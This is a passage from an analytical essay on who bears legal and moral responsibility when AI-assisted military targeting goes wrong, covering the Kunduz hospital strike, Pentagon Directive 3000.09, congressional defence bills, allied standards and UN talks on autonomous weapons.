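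Courts disagree about whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough to convict someone of a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians in the Galić case. The ICC has generally required near certainty that the crime will follow under the Rome Statute. Bo expects trials involving AI to depend increasingly on risk, and on failures to supervise or intervene, because people working with these systems will spend more of their time supervising. When she wrote in 2025, no court had tried a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

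### Whether an AI can be a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to address the difficulty by adapting existing doctrines. They would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" of the people in charge of it. A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to have the system properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to prevent crimes would require the commander to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Discipline would apply to the responsible humans, since punishing software achieves nothing. They would also count programmers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each in charge of a different part of the system.

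Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is based on liability for contributing to a crime. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped supply the weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group's crimes. Scharf and Bazzy argue that an officer who deploys an AI system despite knowing its risks could similarly be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

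Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of a guilty mind. Some scholars have tried to approximate it with an extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which holds members of a group responsible for foreseeable crimes outside the group's plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires the crime to have been foreseeable, that the Cambodian war crimes court rejected it, and that the ICC has never applied it.

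Bo starts from a 2023 argument by another law scholar, Kevin Jon Heller, that human soldiers already go unpunished for honest mistakes, so AI weapons create a new problem only if they widen this accountability gap. Bo agrees that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. Armies may use the word "mistake" to cover failures throughout the targeting process. She thinks courts may have to reconsider what counts as carrying out an attack, what a defendant must have known, and what caused the harm.

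Both articles argue that blame should not stop with whoever pressed the last button. Scharf and Bazzy give prosecutors a theory to try, but the doctrines they borrow fit these cases poorly. Katanga helped people who meant to kill villagers. An AI system has no intentions, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, and if the staff around it honestly believe they are attacking fighters, there may be no criminal purpose for anyone to assist. A programmer who left the project two years ago has no effective control over a targeting headquarters. Bo cites an article by Alessandra Spadaro whose title begins "A Weapon is No Subordinate".

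Bo avoids these difficulties but doesn't offer a complete alternative. She warns that courts could put too much responsibility on operators, or always hold the commander responsible for autonomous weapons. Her approach fits the evidence from targeting better because it allows for errors that arise between people. Scharf and Bazzy are more useful on what a commander should have done beforehand. They focus on distinction and proportionality, although the duty to take precautions fits their examples at least as well. A commander who never had a system tested may have breached that duty, whether or not a court calls the system his subordinate.

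### The hospital at Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. No AI system advised the people involved. US Central Command investigated the attack and released a redacted report in April 2016.

Afghan special forces wanted to clear a building that the Taliban had seized from the country's intelligence service, and they gave its coordinates to the commander of an American special forces team. The commander was at a police compound some distance away and could see neither that building nor the hospital. An air controller on the ground passed the coordinates to the gunship.

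The crew had taken off early to help troops under fire, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. Equipment on the aircraft then failed, so they could not send video or receive electronic messages. Over Kunduz, they believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away, and the distance made their targeting system less accurate. The coordinates led their sensors to an open field, so they looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description and found the hospital.

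The crew had doubts about the target. When the aircraft moved closer, the coordinates pointed to the correct building rather than the hospital. A sensor operator noticed the discrepancy, and the crew asked the controller for a fuller description, but his answer still seemed to fit the hospital. They reported people moving in the compound and saw no hostile acts. The controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people in it were hostile. He also relayed that the commander wanted to "soften" the target, and the crew were unsure what that meant.

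The ground commander authorised the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF reached an American officer by telephone at about 2:20. Headquarters did not understand what was happening until about 2:37, after the firing had stopped.

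The fighting was between a government with foreign allies and an armed group, so Article 57 did not apply directly, but customary law requires much the same precautions. The ground commander decided on the attack, so he had to do everything feasible to verify the target. He relied on a description from Afghan troops and could not see what the crew were looking at. The staff at Bagram had the information that would have stopped the attack, but they had only about a minute to use it.

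The crew's position is less clear. They did part of what Quéguiner recommends by reporting the discrepancy and asking for confirmation. On a strict reading, it had not yet "become apparent" that the building was a hospital, since nobody on board knew this. But the coordinates were for one building and the guns were aimed at another. The crew had no basis for assuming that the planners were right, because the planners could not see which building the crew had chosen. The crew should have held fire until somebody resolved the contradiction.

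Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It disciplined sixteen people, including a general and members of the aircrew and special forces. One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, while others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that the term "war crime" usually applies only to intentional acts, and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

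Human rights groups objected that recklessness can be enough for a war crime, as it was in the Galić case. Military law also has lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, that do not require an intention to harm civilians. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, but the American and Afghan governments did not consent, so the military that carried out the attack also decided how serious the failures were.

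### The same attack with an AI system

Suppose an AI system had compared the Afghan troops' description of the building with satellite images and returned the coordinates of the hospital, and everyone else had acted as they did in 2015.

| Person | In 2015 | With the location supplied by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew | The coordinates and the chosen building did not match | They match, so the crew lose their best reason for doubt |
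| Ground commander | Relied on Afghan troops and could not see the target | Still has to verify it, and needs to know how the system chose it |
| Staff at Bagram | Could have compared the coordinates with the no-strike list | Can make exactly the same comparison |
| Developers and testers | Not involved | May share responsibility if they knew the system confused hospitals with government buildings |

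The crew would be less to blame, because a consistent error is harder to notice than a contradiction. They would still have seen people walking about without doing anything hostile. The staff at Bagram would be just as much at fault as before, because they would have received the same coordinates and their check did not depend on how anyone had found the building.

The commander's responsibility would depend on what he knew about the system. If good tests had shown that it could match descriptions to buildings, relying on it might be more reasonable than relying on a description passed through several people. If a test report had warned that it often picked hospitals, he would have had a much stronger reason to check. A prosecutor would still struggle to prove that he intended to attack a hospital, because knowing of the risk would not prove that he knew this building was one.

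### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers and lawyers think cases like this one leave a "responsibility gap". The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a well-known version of the argument in 2007, about autonomous weapons that choose their own targets. Applied to targeting more generally, it has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a death only if they could foresee and control what led to it.
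2. The developers of a learning system cannot foresee or control each of its outputs.
3. Commanders and operators cannot do so either.
4. A machine cannot be responsible, because it has no intentions and nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. In a just war, somebody must be able to answer for each wrongful death.

If all five claims are true, armies should not use such systems. The fourth is the least controversial, and Scharf and Bazzy accept it. The fifth is a moral claim that many people share, although armies already fall short of the standard it sets when a missile malfunctions or a soldier makes an honest mistake.

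The second and third premises are the weakest. A commander who has seen the test results can foresee that the system will get some buildings wrong, and roughly how often, even if he may not foresee which ones. People are commonly held responsible for such risks. For example, a hospital that knows a drug pump fails once in a thousand uses cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which patient would die.

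The premises of the responsibility-gap argument are weaker still for decision-support systems, because a person has to adopt each recommendation. Commanders also decide how their staff use the system, and remain answerable for those choices even when an individual output surprises them. A reviewer with 20 seconds for each name has no real control, as defenders of the argument can point out, but whoever set that pace does.

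The argument holds in a narrower form. Foreseeing a rate of error may be enough to show negligence and perhaps recklessness, but the most serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge. A person can therefore deserve blame for a death even though no international court could convict them for it. Heller is right that this also happens without AI, but Bo's reply still matters because the fact that careless attacks already go unpunished is a poor reason to accept more of them.

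### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will be. She studied aviation accidents and found that as automation took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed with the pilot. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. Bo cites this work as a warning about targeting and notes a similar tendency in some accidents involving autonomous cars.

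An approver in a targeting headquarters could easily end up in this position. His name is on the approval, his decision comes just before the attack, and a rule that humans make the final decision seems to prove that he was in control. The lawyer Jonathan Kwik, whom Bo cites, uses the term "forced error" for a human error that earlier conditions in the system made inevitable. An inquiry that examines only the approver will miss those conditions.

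The military record is mixed. The inquiry into the Tornado shot down over Kuwait found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules and traced the causes to people outside the battery. After Kunduz, the military disciplined people ranging from aircrew to a general. These cases show that inquiries can hold more senior people responsible, although in both cases senior officers would have found it awkward to blame only the people directly involved. Elish's claim describes a common tendency, but investigators can resist it if they have the evidence.

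Logs are part of that evidence, and they could clear an operator as well as incriminate one. A good log would record what the system recommended, the data it used, what appeared on each person's screen, how long they looked at it, who set the threshold, and whether anyone overrode a warning. If an AI system had chosen the hospital at Kunduz as a target, a log could show whether the commander had seen a low confidence score or whether the software had left it off his screen.

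Scharf and Bazzy point out that a system may have changed by the time investigators examine it, so they may be unable to reconstruct how it worked during the attack. An army would need to preserve the exact version of the software and its data along with the log. Even then, a log can lead an inquiry to focus on the operator, because it records every click by a junior officer but not the meeting at which a general demanded more targets. Investigators also need the orders, minutes and test reports. Someone independent needs to read all these records, because an army that keeps its own logs secret can choose which ones to mention.

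### The state's own responsibility

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. A claimant does not have to identify the officer who made the mistake or prove that he intended it. If the headquarters as a whole failed to take feasible precautions, the state is responsible even though one office had the outdated file and another had the launch order.

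Holding the state responsible avoids much of the difficulty over intent, and a state cannot escape responsibility by blaming a contractor's software that its own forces chose to use. But not every attack that hits civilians breaches the law. If the state's forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, they may have complied with Article 57, and the victims' families may have no legal claim.

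Even a strong claim is hard to enforce. Families usually cannot sue a foreign state over its military operations, and their own government may not want to press the case against an ally. After Kunduz, the United States offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It called the money for families condolence payments, which it could make without accepting that it owed compensation.

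## How government rules divide oversight

A state that may have to answer for the failures of a whole headquarters has good reason to decide in advance who tests, approves and supervises its weapons. The main American rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Its best-known sentence requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

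That sentence is about design, so a weapon can meet it by giving people the means to exercise judgement, even if they exercise very little in a particular attack. Two other passages in the directive deal with conduct. One requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The other repeats a 2020 principle that the department's personnel will exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.

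### One duty for three roles

The directive lists authorising, directing and operating a weapon separately, so a general can hardly claim that only the crew used it. But all three roles carry the same duty. Applied to Ekelhof's F-16 mission, the directive would require appropriate care from the commander who approved the attack, the staff who directed it and the pilot who carried it out. It would not assign anyone the task of checking whether the army had left the compound.

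The phrase "commanders and operators" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each of them must be able to judge the attack, or that they must be able to do so between them. A pilot who bombs through cloud can judge very little, so that mission would comply only if the judgement at headquarters counts for both the commander and the pilot.

The duties are more specific for people further from the attack, as the table shows.

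| Who | Main duties under the directive | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Military departments | Test the weapon, arrange a legal review, and certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement | Test results, the legal review, training certificates |
| Senior Pentagon officials | Approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding | Two sets of signed approvals |
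| Combatant commanders, who run operations | Use the weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval | Whether the actual use matched the approved use |
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Use appropriate care and follow the law and the rules of engagement | Whether they obeyed the law and their orders; "care" has no set measure |

Some of the design requirements would help an operator directly. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and they must show the system's status. The sailors on the Gettysburg lacked that kind of information and did not know that their IFF was down.

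A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. For a drone that searches for its own targets, a limit of ten minutes and two square kilometres, for example, may protect civilians better than a supervisor does, because it still applies when the supervisor is looking at another screen.

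### Which weapons get a senior review

The directive allows autonomous weapons, but the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new one before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

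Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this extra review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description when it protects a base from missiles. The exemption makes sense for a defence that has seconds to work, but it covers the kind of system that shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait. Exempt weapons still require testing, training and legal review.

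The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. If engineers keep retraining the software, a commander may be using a different version from the one they learned, and somebody has to decide whether the changes are substantial enough to require a new review.

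Orders can determine how much autonomy a weapon has in practice, as with Patriot's two modes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision to engage.

The boundary can also move during an attack. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. Under the directive, a particular formation is specific enough to count as a target an operator has selected. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could search the area for individual tanks, but they might then attack vehicles that were never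 in the formation. It is unclear whether the brigade commander's approval would still cover those attacks. In Just Security's view, it would also be unclear how to assign command responsibility if one of those attacks broke the law.

A commander could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the order what the drones should do if the formation breaks up. The directive's requirement to stop or seek input also supports giving such instructions, but a swarm that has lost its radio link cannot contact an operator, so the commander would have to choose between letting it search and calling off the attack.

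### Software that only advises

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers software that ranks targets when that software is part of a weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes features that point out possible targets to an operator. The same software on a computer at headquarters may fall outside the directive.

A lawyer could try to argue that a planning program that sends coordinates straight to a missile is part of the weapon system. That argument would be harder to make for a program that summarises reports or suggests buildings to an analyst, although the attack may depend just as much on that program's output.

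The directive's definitions also do not match how targets are chosen in a planned attack. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose targets are selected by an operator, and an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. In a planned attack, analysts, planners and a commander select the target and pass it to the operator. The definitions therefore suit a tank crew that picks targets through a sight much better than a missile crew that is given a list of coordinates.

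The strike on Minab shows the gap. A Tomahawk could pass every test in the directive and hit exactly the point its crew entered. The failure lay in the data and decisions that produced that point, and none of the directive's weapon reviews would examine a ten-year-old entry in a target database. The law and the rules of engagement still applied to the staff who used the entry, but no equivalent of the directive's approvals and operator certificates covered the software that handled it.

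AI agents may make the boundary harder to draw. Just Security cites the company Scale AI, which describes "agentic warfare" as AI that can plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. A commander could then supervise a network of programs and weapons that makes many decisions even though no single weapon in it is very autonomous.

### The April revision of targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The revision describes future systems in which AI could start some steps while a responsible person supervises.

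How much this changes depends on which steps AI may start, and Amoussou does not list them. A program that orders a new satellite image when a launcher moves could make an attack safer. If the program nominated the launcher as a target, chose a weapon and drafted the order, an officer would decide only after most of the work was done. The officer could still refuse, but other staff might already be waiting for the proposal.

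For those steps, the person would be on the loop instead of in it. The commander would have to exercise more judgement beforehand in setting limits, such as which events may trigger the program and how far it may go before somebody must agree.

A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control every engagement. The official's claims could both be true even if AI has a large role, since a program can start and prepare nearly everything and leave the final approval to an officer.

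The passage on AI may also describe what commanders should prepare for rather than what they are already allowed to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), the manual for writing joint doctrine, introduced a "futures chapter" in November 2025, and the passage may be in such a chapter. Outsiders cannot check this while the doctrine remains unpublished.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), the service has added updates from the new joint doctrine to its own, including 50 revised definitions, and introduced requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The requirements came after Hegseth reportedly cut the Pentagon's staff for that work. They will help civilians only if headquarters have staff to carry them out.

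### The June memorandum

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue the update and required a review every year afterwards. The updated directive must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI with care and that its systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

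Software could follow the chain of command and still leave the people in it with little to do. A program could include every required officer, with a button for each, without giving them the time and evidence they need to disagree. The quoted instruction does not rule this out.

The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. There was no public sign of an update by early December, so the 2023 text was apparently still the latest public version. The Pentagon could have finished an update and kept it internal, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

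Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering for the update, and told NOTUS he had received no reply. He feared the department would move too fast, and that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft identification experiments, had worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He was less worried, and expected the armed forces to want reliable weapons whatever the directive said.

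A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not guarantee this, since it lets officials approve autonomous weapons. In February 2024, the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, told The Washington Times that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, but that somebody would always be accountable.

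The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". This rules out blaming the software but does not divide responsibility between the operator and the generals, so each could blame the other.

American policy on nuclear weapons is firmer. DiNapoli notes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the White House prohibits agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" brings advice within the rule. Directive 3000.09 has no similar wording to protect the human role in preparing an ordinary strike. DiNapoli wants the department to adopt "meaningful human control", a standard that many campaigners against autonomous weapons also favour.

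### The defence bills in Congress

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between legislators and the Pentagon before the 2027 bill. The House and Senate armed services committees both proposed rules for AI that helps plan attacks, but they took different approaches.

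The House committee wanted to extend Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's provision would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The provision covers operational planning, target development, recommendations to engage and the choice of weapons. Maven's work in Iran would fall under several of these. The Pentagon would still decide what the guidelines said and who had to follow them.

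The Senate committee's bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 applies that phrase to how engineers design a weapon, but the bill would apply it to how staff use software to plan, which is much closer to the decisions that failed at Minab. NOTUS found no detail in the bill about what the judgment should consist of, so a planning team might satisfy the requirement with a two-hour review of each building or with one general's signature on a list.

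The Senate bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. These duties are easier to enforce, because a committee can see whether a report has arrived. They would not cover an advisory tool that isn't connected to an autonomous weapon.

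Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called the House provision a "big change". He said that planners now ask AI which objects to attack and with what, not only how to destroy a given object. In a conventional planning group, people with different expertise check one another as they work. AI might consider the same factors, but he thinks it is almost impossible to find out how it reached its answer. If he is right, a rule that requires one person to review the answer would replace a group's checks with one person's.

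Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported oversight. But he worried that controls suited to today's software could stay in place after better software arrives, and that commanders would lose opportunities as a result. Keeping a control too long does harm, but so does removing one because of a test that does not resemble the next war.

The Senate committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Negotiators released a compromise text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. It contains a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. On 9 December, when the compromise was still a draft, *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel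 oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) described the bill's attempts to rein in Hegseth. Neither committee's proposal on AI planning was law then, and enacted wording can differ a good deal from a committee's.

Few specific restrictions apply to advisory AI until a statute or a new directive takes effect. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN (carried by ABC 17 News) that the question was how fast to "run with scissors", and that the current approach was to sprint.

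### British, NATO and Australian standards

America's allies use similar wording in their standards, but the differences matter when someone has to apply them. The Cove compares several of these standards.

| Government or alliance | Document | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| United Kingdom | Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, November 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" |
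| NATO | Principles of Responsible Use, October 2021, revised July 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |

JSP 936 and NATO's principles cover AI in defence generally, so they apply to advisory software that the American directive leaves out. They are less specific than the directive about what must happen before a new weapon enters service.

Oversight is a different activity from judgement. If software prepares 40 attacks for one night and a commander watches them on a display with the power to stop any of them, the commander is clearly overseeing the attacks. But this may involve little judgement about any one target, unless the commander or somebody on the staff examined the evidence for it. A commander who studies one target for a week and then releases a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised a good deal of judgement, but can oversee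 nothing after the launch.

*Ambitious, safe, responsible*, Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI, uses a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control". The word "control" suggests that the person can change what happens. But the policy refers to control through human involvement that suits the context, which restores most of the flexibility, since a ministry could decide that missile defence calls for very little involvement.

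NATO's wording adds that clear human responsibility must apply. An investigator could check this by looking for a person whom everyone recognised as responsible before the attack. NATO's more than thirty members can agree on the principle more easily than on who that person should be. One ally's analysts may pass a target to a second ally's commander, who passes it to a third ally's pilot, and NATO's wording does not specify which of them is responsible if the analysts were wrong.

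Australia has a March 2026 defence policy on AI, but The Cove argues that the country still has to choose its own standard for command responsibility when algorithms help select targets. Australian officers have the general duties of commanders under the law of armed conflict. According to The Cove, however, no national standard says how much human judgement, oversight or control a commander must secure before acting on an algorithm's recommendation, so each unit has to work it out or accept whatever its software allows.

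### When a partner's tool follows another standard

An ally without its own standard for human oversight may unintentionally adopt another country's. If Australian officers join an American headquarters and use its targeting software, the menus, default settings and approval buttons will reflect American decisions about when a person should intervene. The Cove raises this problem for Australia, but a British commander would face it too. Joint Service Publication 936 could require oversight at a stage where the American software has no obvious way to pause.

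A commander may receive a proposed target, such as a building, that an ally's software ranked and the ally's staff approved under the ally's rules. The building may still fail the commander's own rules, because allies can differ over what counts as a military target, who must review it and which treaties bind them. For example, the United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, but the United States is not.

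Before the operation, the commander should therefore have the ally explain what the software was tested on, how old its data may be, what its threshold is, and at which points a person examines the evidence rather than just passing it on. Staff can then compare this with their national rules and add whatever is missing. If British rules required a check that the American process omits, the British commander could ask the ally to perform it or assign it to a British analyst.

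The ally will sometimes refuse to share the information, perhaps because it came from a secret source. The commander can then treat the recommendation as a lead that requires separate confirmation. If confirmation is impossible and the target can wait, declining the recommendation is safer, at least for forces under national command. If the target is a missile about to launch, the commander may have to rely on the ally's word, so it helps to decide beforehand how far to trust it.

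Applying the stricter of two standards usually works when one requires more checking than the other, but it fails when they require different things. A rule that somebody must watch a weapon throughout its flight may favour a drone with a video link, while a rule that a senior officer must approve the exact target may favour a missile with fixed coordinates. The commander then has to satisfy the national rules and tell the ally which attacks those rules exclude.

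Approval by both an ally and a British commander can also be a weaker check than it appears. The ally's staff may assume that the commander will examine the building closely, while the commander assumes that the staff already have. If both rely on the same database entry, the second approval adds almost nothing, as in the calculation about reviewers who share evidence. A written agreement on who checks the latest image would be more useful than another approval.

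### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2016 they created a group of government experts on the subject. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments have missed that goal, partly because they cannot agree on what a fully autonomous weapon is.

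Governments also disagree about the human role. Supporters of "meaningful human control" want people to be able to determine what a weapon does, although they differ over what makes control meaningful. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2016 statement described by Just Security, its delegation said the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon's environment. According to The Cove, 42 states made a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025, saying they wanted to move from discussion to negotiating an agreement.

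In November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting international rules but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they do not cover software that only recommends targets. An agreement limited to those weapons would exclude Lavender, Gospel and Maven, because a person approves the attack and a separate weapon carries it out. States could try to widen the talks to include such software, but many of them already use it, which might make agreement even harder.

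The boundary could also give governments a way around the rules. Suppose an agreement bans drones that choose and attack people by themselves. An army could add an operator who sees a label for two seconds and presses a button, and describe the drone's software as advisory. To prevent this, the drafters would have to specify what the operator must know and be able to do, not just require that a person take part. Such a definition might also be useful for decision-support systems, even if it did not bind the people who use them.

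### Flexible words and checkable duties

The best argument for a word such as "appropriate" is that it has to cover very different decisions. The Patriot crew in the Kuwait case had about a minute to decide. The planners at Central Command could have spent several minutes on a recent photograph, because their target was a building and would not move. A rule requiring three minutes of human review for every target would keep a Patriot crew from stopping a missile in time, yet three minutes might be far too short for an analyst who has to compare ten years of images. Just Security lists the weapon's function, the time available, the environment and the ways the weapon might fail among the factors that determine how much judgement is enough.

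Changing technology is another reason for flexible wording. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date in six months. Horowitz said he and his colleagues had written the 2023 directive to adapt to new technology. A rule about the confidence scores that software produces today, for example, might not apply to software that produces a written argument instead.

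The phrase "appropriate levels" of judgement is hard to apply in an investigation. Suppose a commander approves 200 recommended targets in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. The commander can say that the staff had already exercised judgement, the staff can say that the final judgement belonged to the commander, and the operator can cite the judgement of both. Because "appropriate levels" may refer to all their judgement combined, an investigator may be unable to show that any one of them did too little.

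An order could instead require a named analyst to look at an image less than a week old before anyone approves a building as a target. A log would show whether the analyst did so. At Minab, such an order would at least have produced a recent picture of the school, and if nobody had looked at it, investigators would have known whose duty it was. Gillibrand, the New York Democrat behind some of the Senate provisions, wants lethal decisions to involve "a conscience, not just an algorithm", and this kind of order would give the people making those decisions recent evidence to consider.

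A precise duty can still be a bad one. Officers reviewing the names Lavender produced reportedly had to check that the target was a man. That rule was precise, and an officer could follow it in seconds and prove it afterwards, but could still approve the wrong man. Staff who work from a checklist may also stop looking for dangers it omits. A broad duty of care helps here because an officer who notices something odd cannot justify ignoring it by saying that no rule mentioned it.

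A vague standard such as "appropriate" is easier to defend in a directive that covers every weapon in the American armed forces than in the orders for one campaign. A commander writing those orders knows the software, the kinds of target and roughly how much time there is, and can replace "appropriate" with a named person, a deadline and a list of evidence. The 2023 directive provides some of this detail for weapons through its approvals, certificates and limits on time and area. It lets commanders write similarly specific orders for software that proposes targets, but does not require them to.

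## Proposals for dividing the roles

Before writing detailed orders for targeting software, a commander must decide who has to understand an attack well enough to judge it. There are three main proposals. Article 36, a British campaign group, wants a well-informed person to judge each attack. Ekelhof wants to assess the military organisation as a whole, because people at many stages share control. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, would let commanders think decisions through in advance and record them as binding instructions for an autonomous system.

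### A judgement for every attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which set three requirements. The operator and the planners must know about the target area, the reason each target was suggested, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must take deliberate action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

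Article 36 (2016) later argued that the law of armed conflict applies to people, not machines. A weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of a tank does not apply the law; it carries out a process that a commander expected. The duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm also apply to each attack, so a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

The group worries that armies will get round this by stretching the meaning of "an attack". If a commander could describe a month-long drone search of a whole province as one attack, a single judgement would cover every strike in it. Article 36 (2024) proposed a treaty that would oblige users to limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, because longer periods and larger areas make it harder to predict what the weapon will encounter.

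This position extends beyond the operator. The 2013 paper requires information for "a human operator, and others responsible for attack planning", and the 2016 paper refers mostly to the commander. It allows the information to come from many people and machines, provided it comes together somewhere and makes an informed judgement possible. But it does not count a person as in control if they press a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding why.

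If meaningful human control requires the operator to understand the attack, many ordinary attacks lack it. An F-16 pilot who bombs through cloud knows little beyond the target package. Either that attack lacks meaningful human control, even though everyone did their job, or the judgement at headquarters counts, and the operator need not be the one who judges. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, add that an enemy can jam the link between a person and a machine, and that direct control gives up the speed that armies buy autonomous systems for.

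Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, objects to each of the three requirements. She argues that the law already obliges attackers to gather information, and that requiring an operator to approve each engagement defeats the purpose of autonomy. She also argues that accountability matters only after an attack, so it has no effect on how the system behaves. Her objection to approving each engagement is the most serious, at least for defence against missiles. Her objection about accountability seems too strong, because people who expect to answer for an attack may check more carefully or set tighter limits beforehand.

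Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (March 2026) goes further, calling on states to stop using software's target recommendations until international rules exist. Article 36 wants these rules to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death. That would be hard to apply when an analyst had also checked the target, since somebody would have to decide how much the check contributed.

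### Control across the organisation

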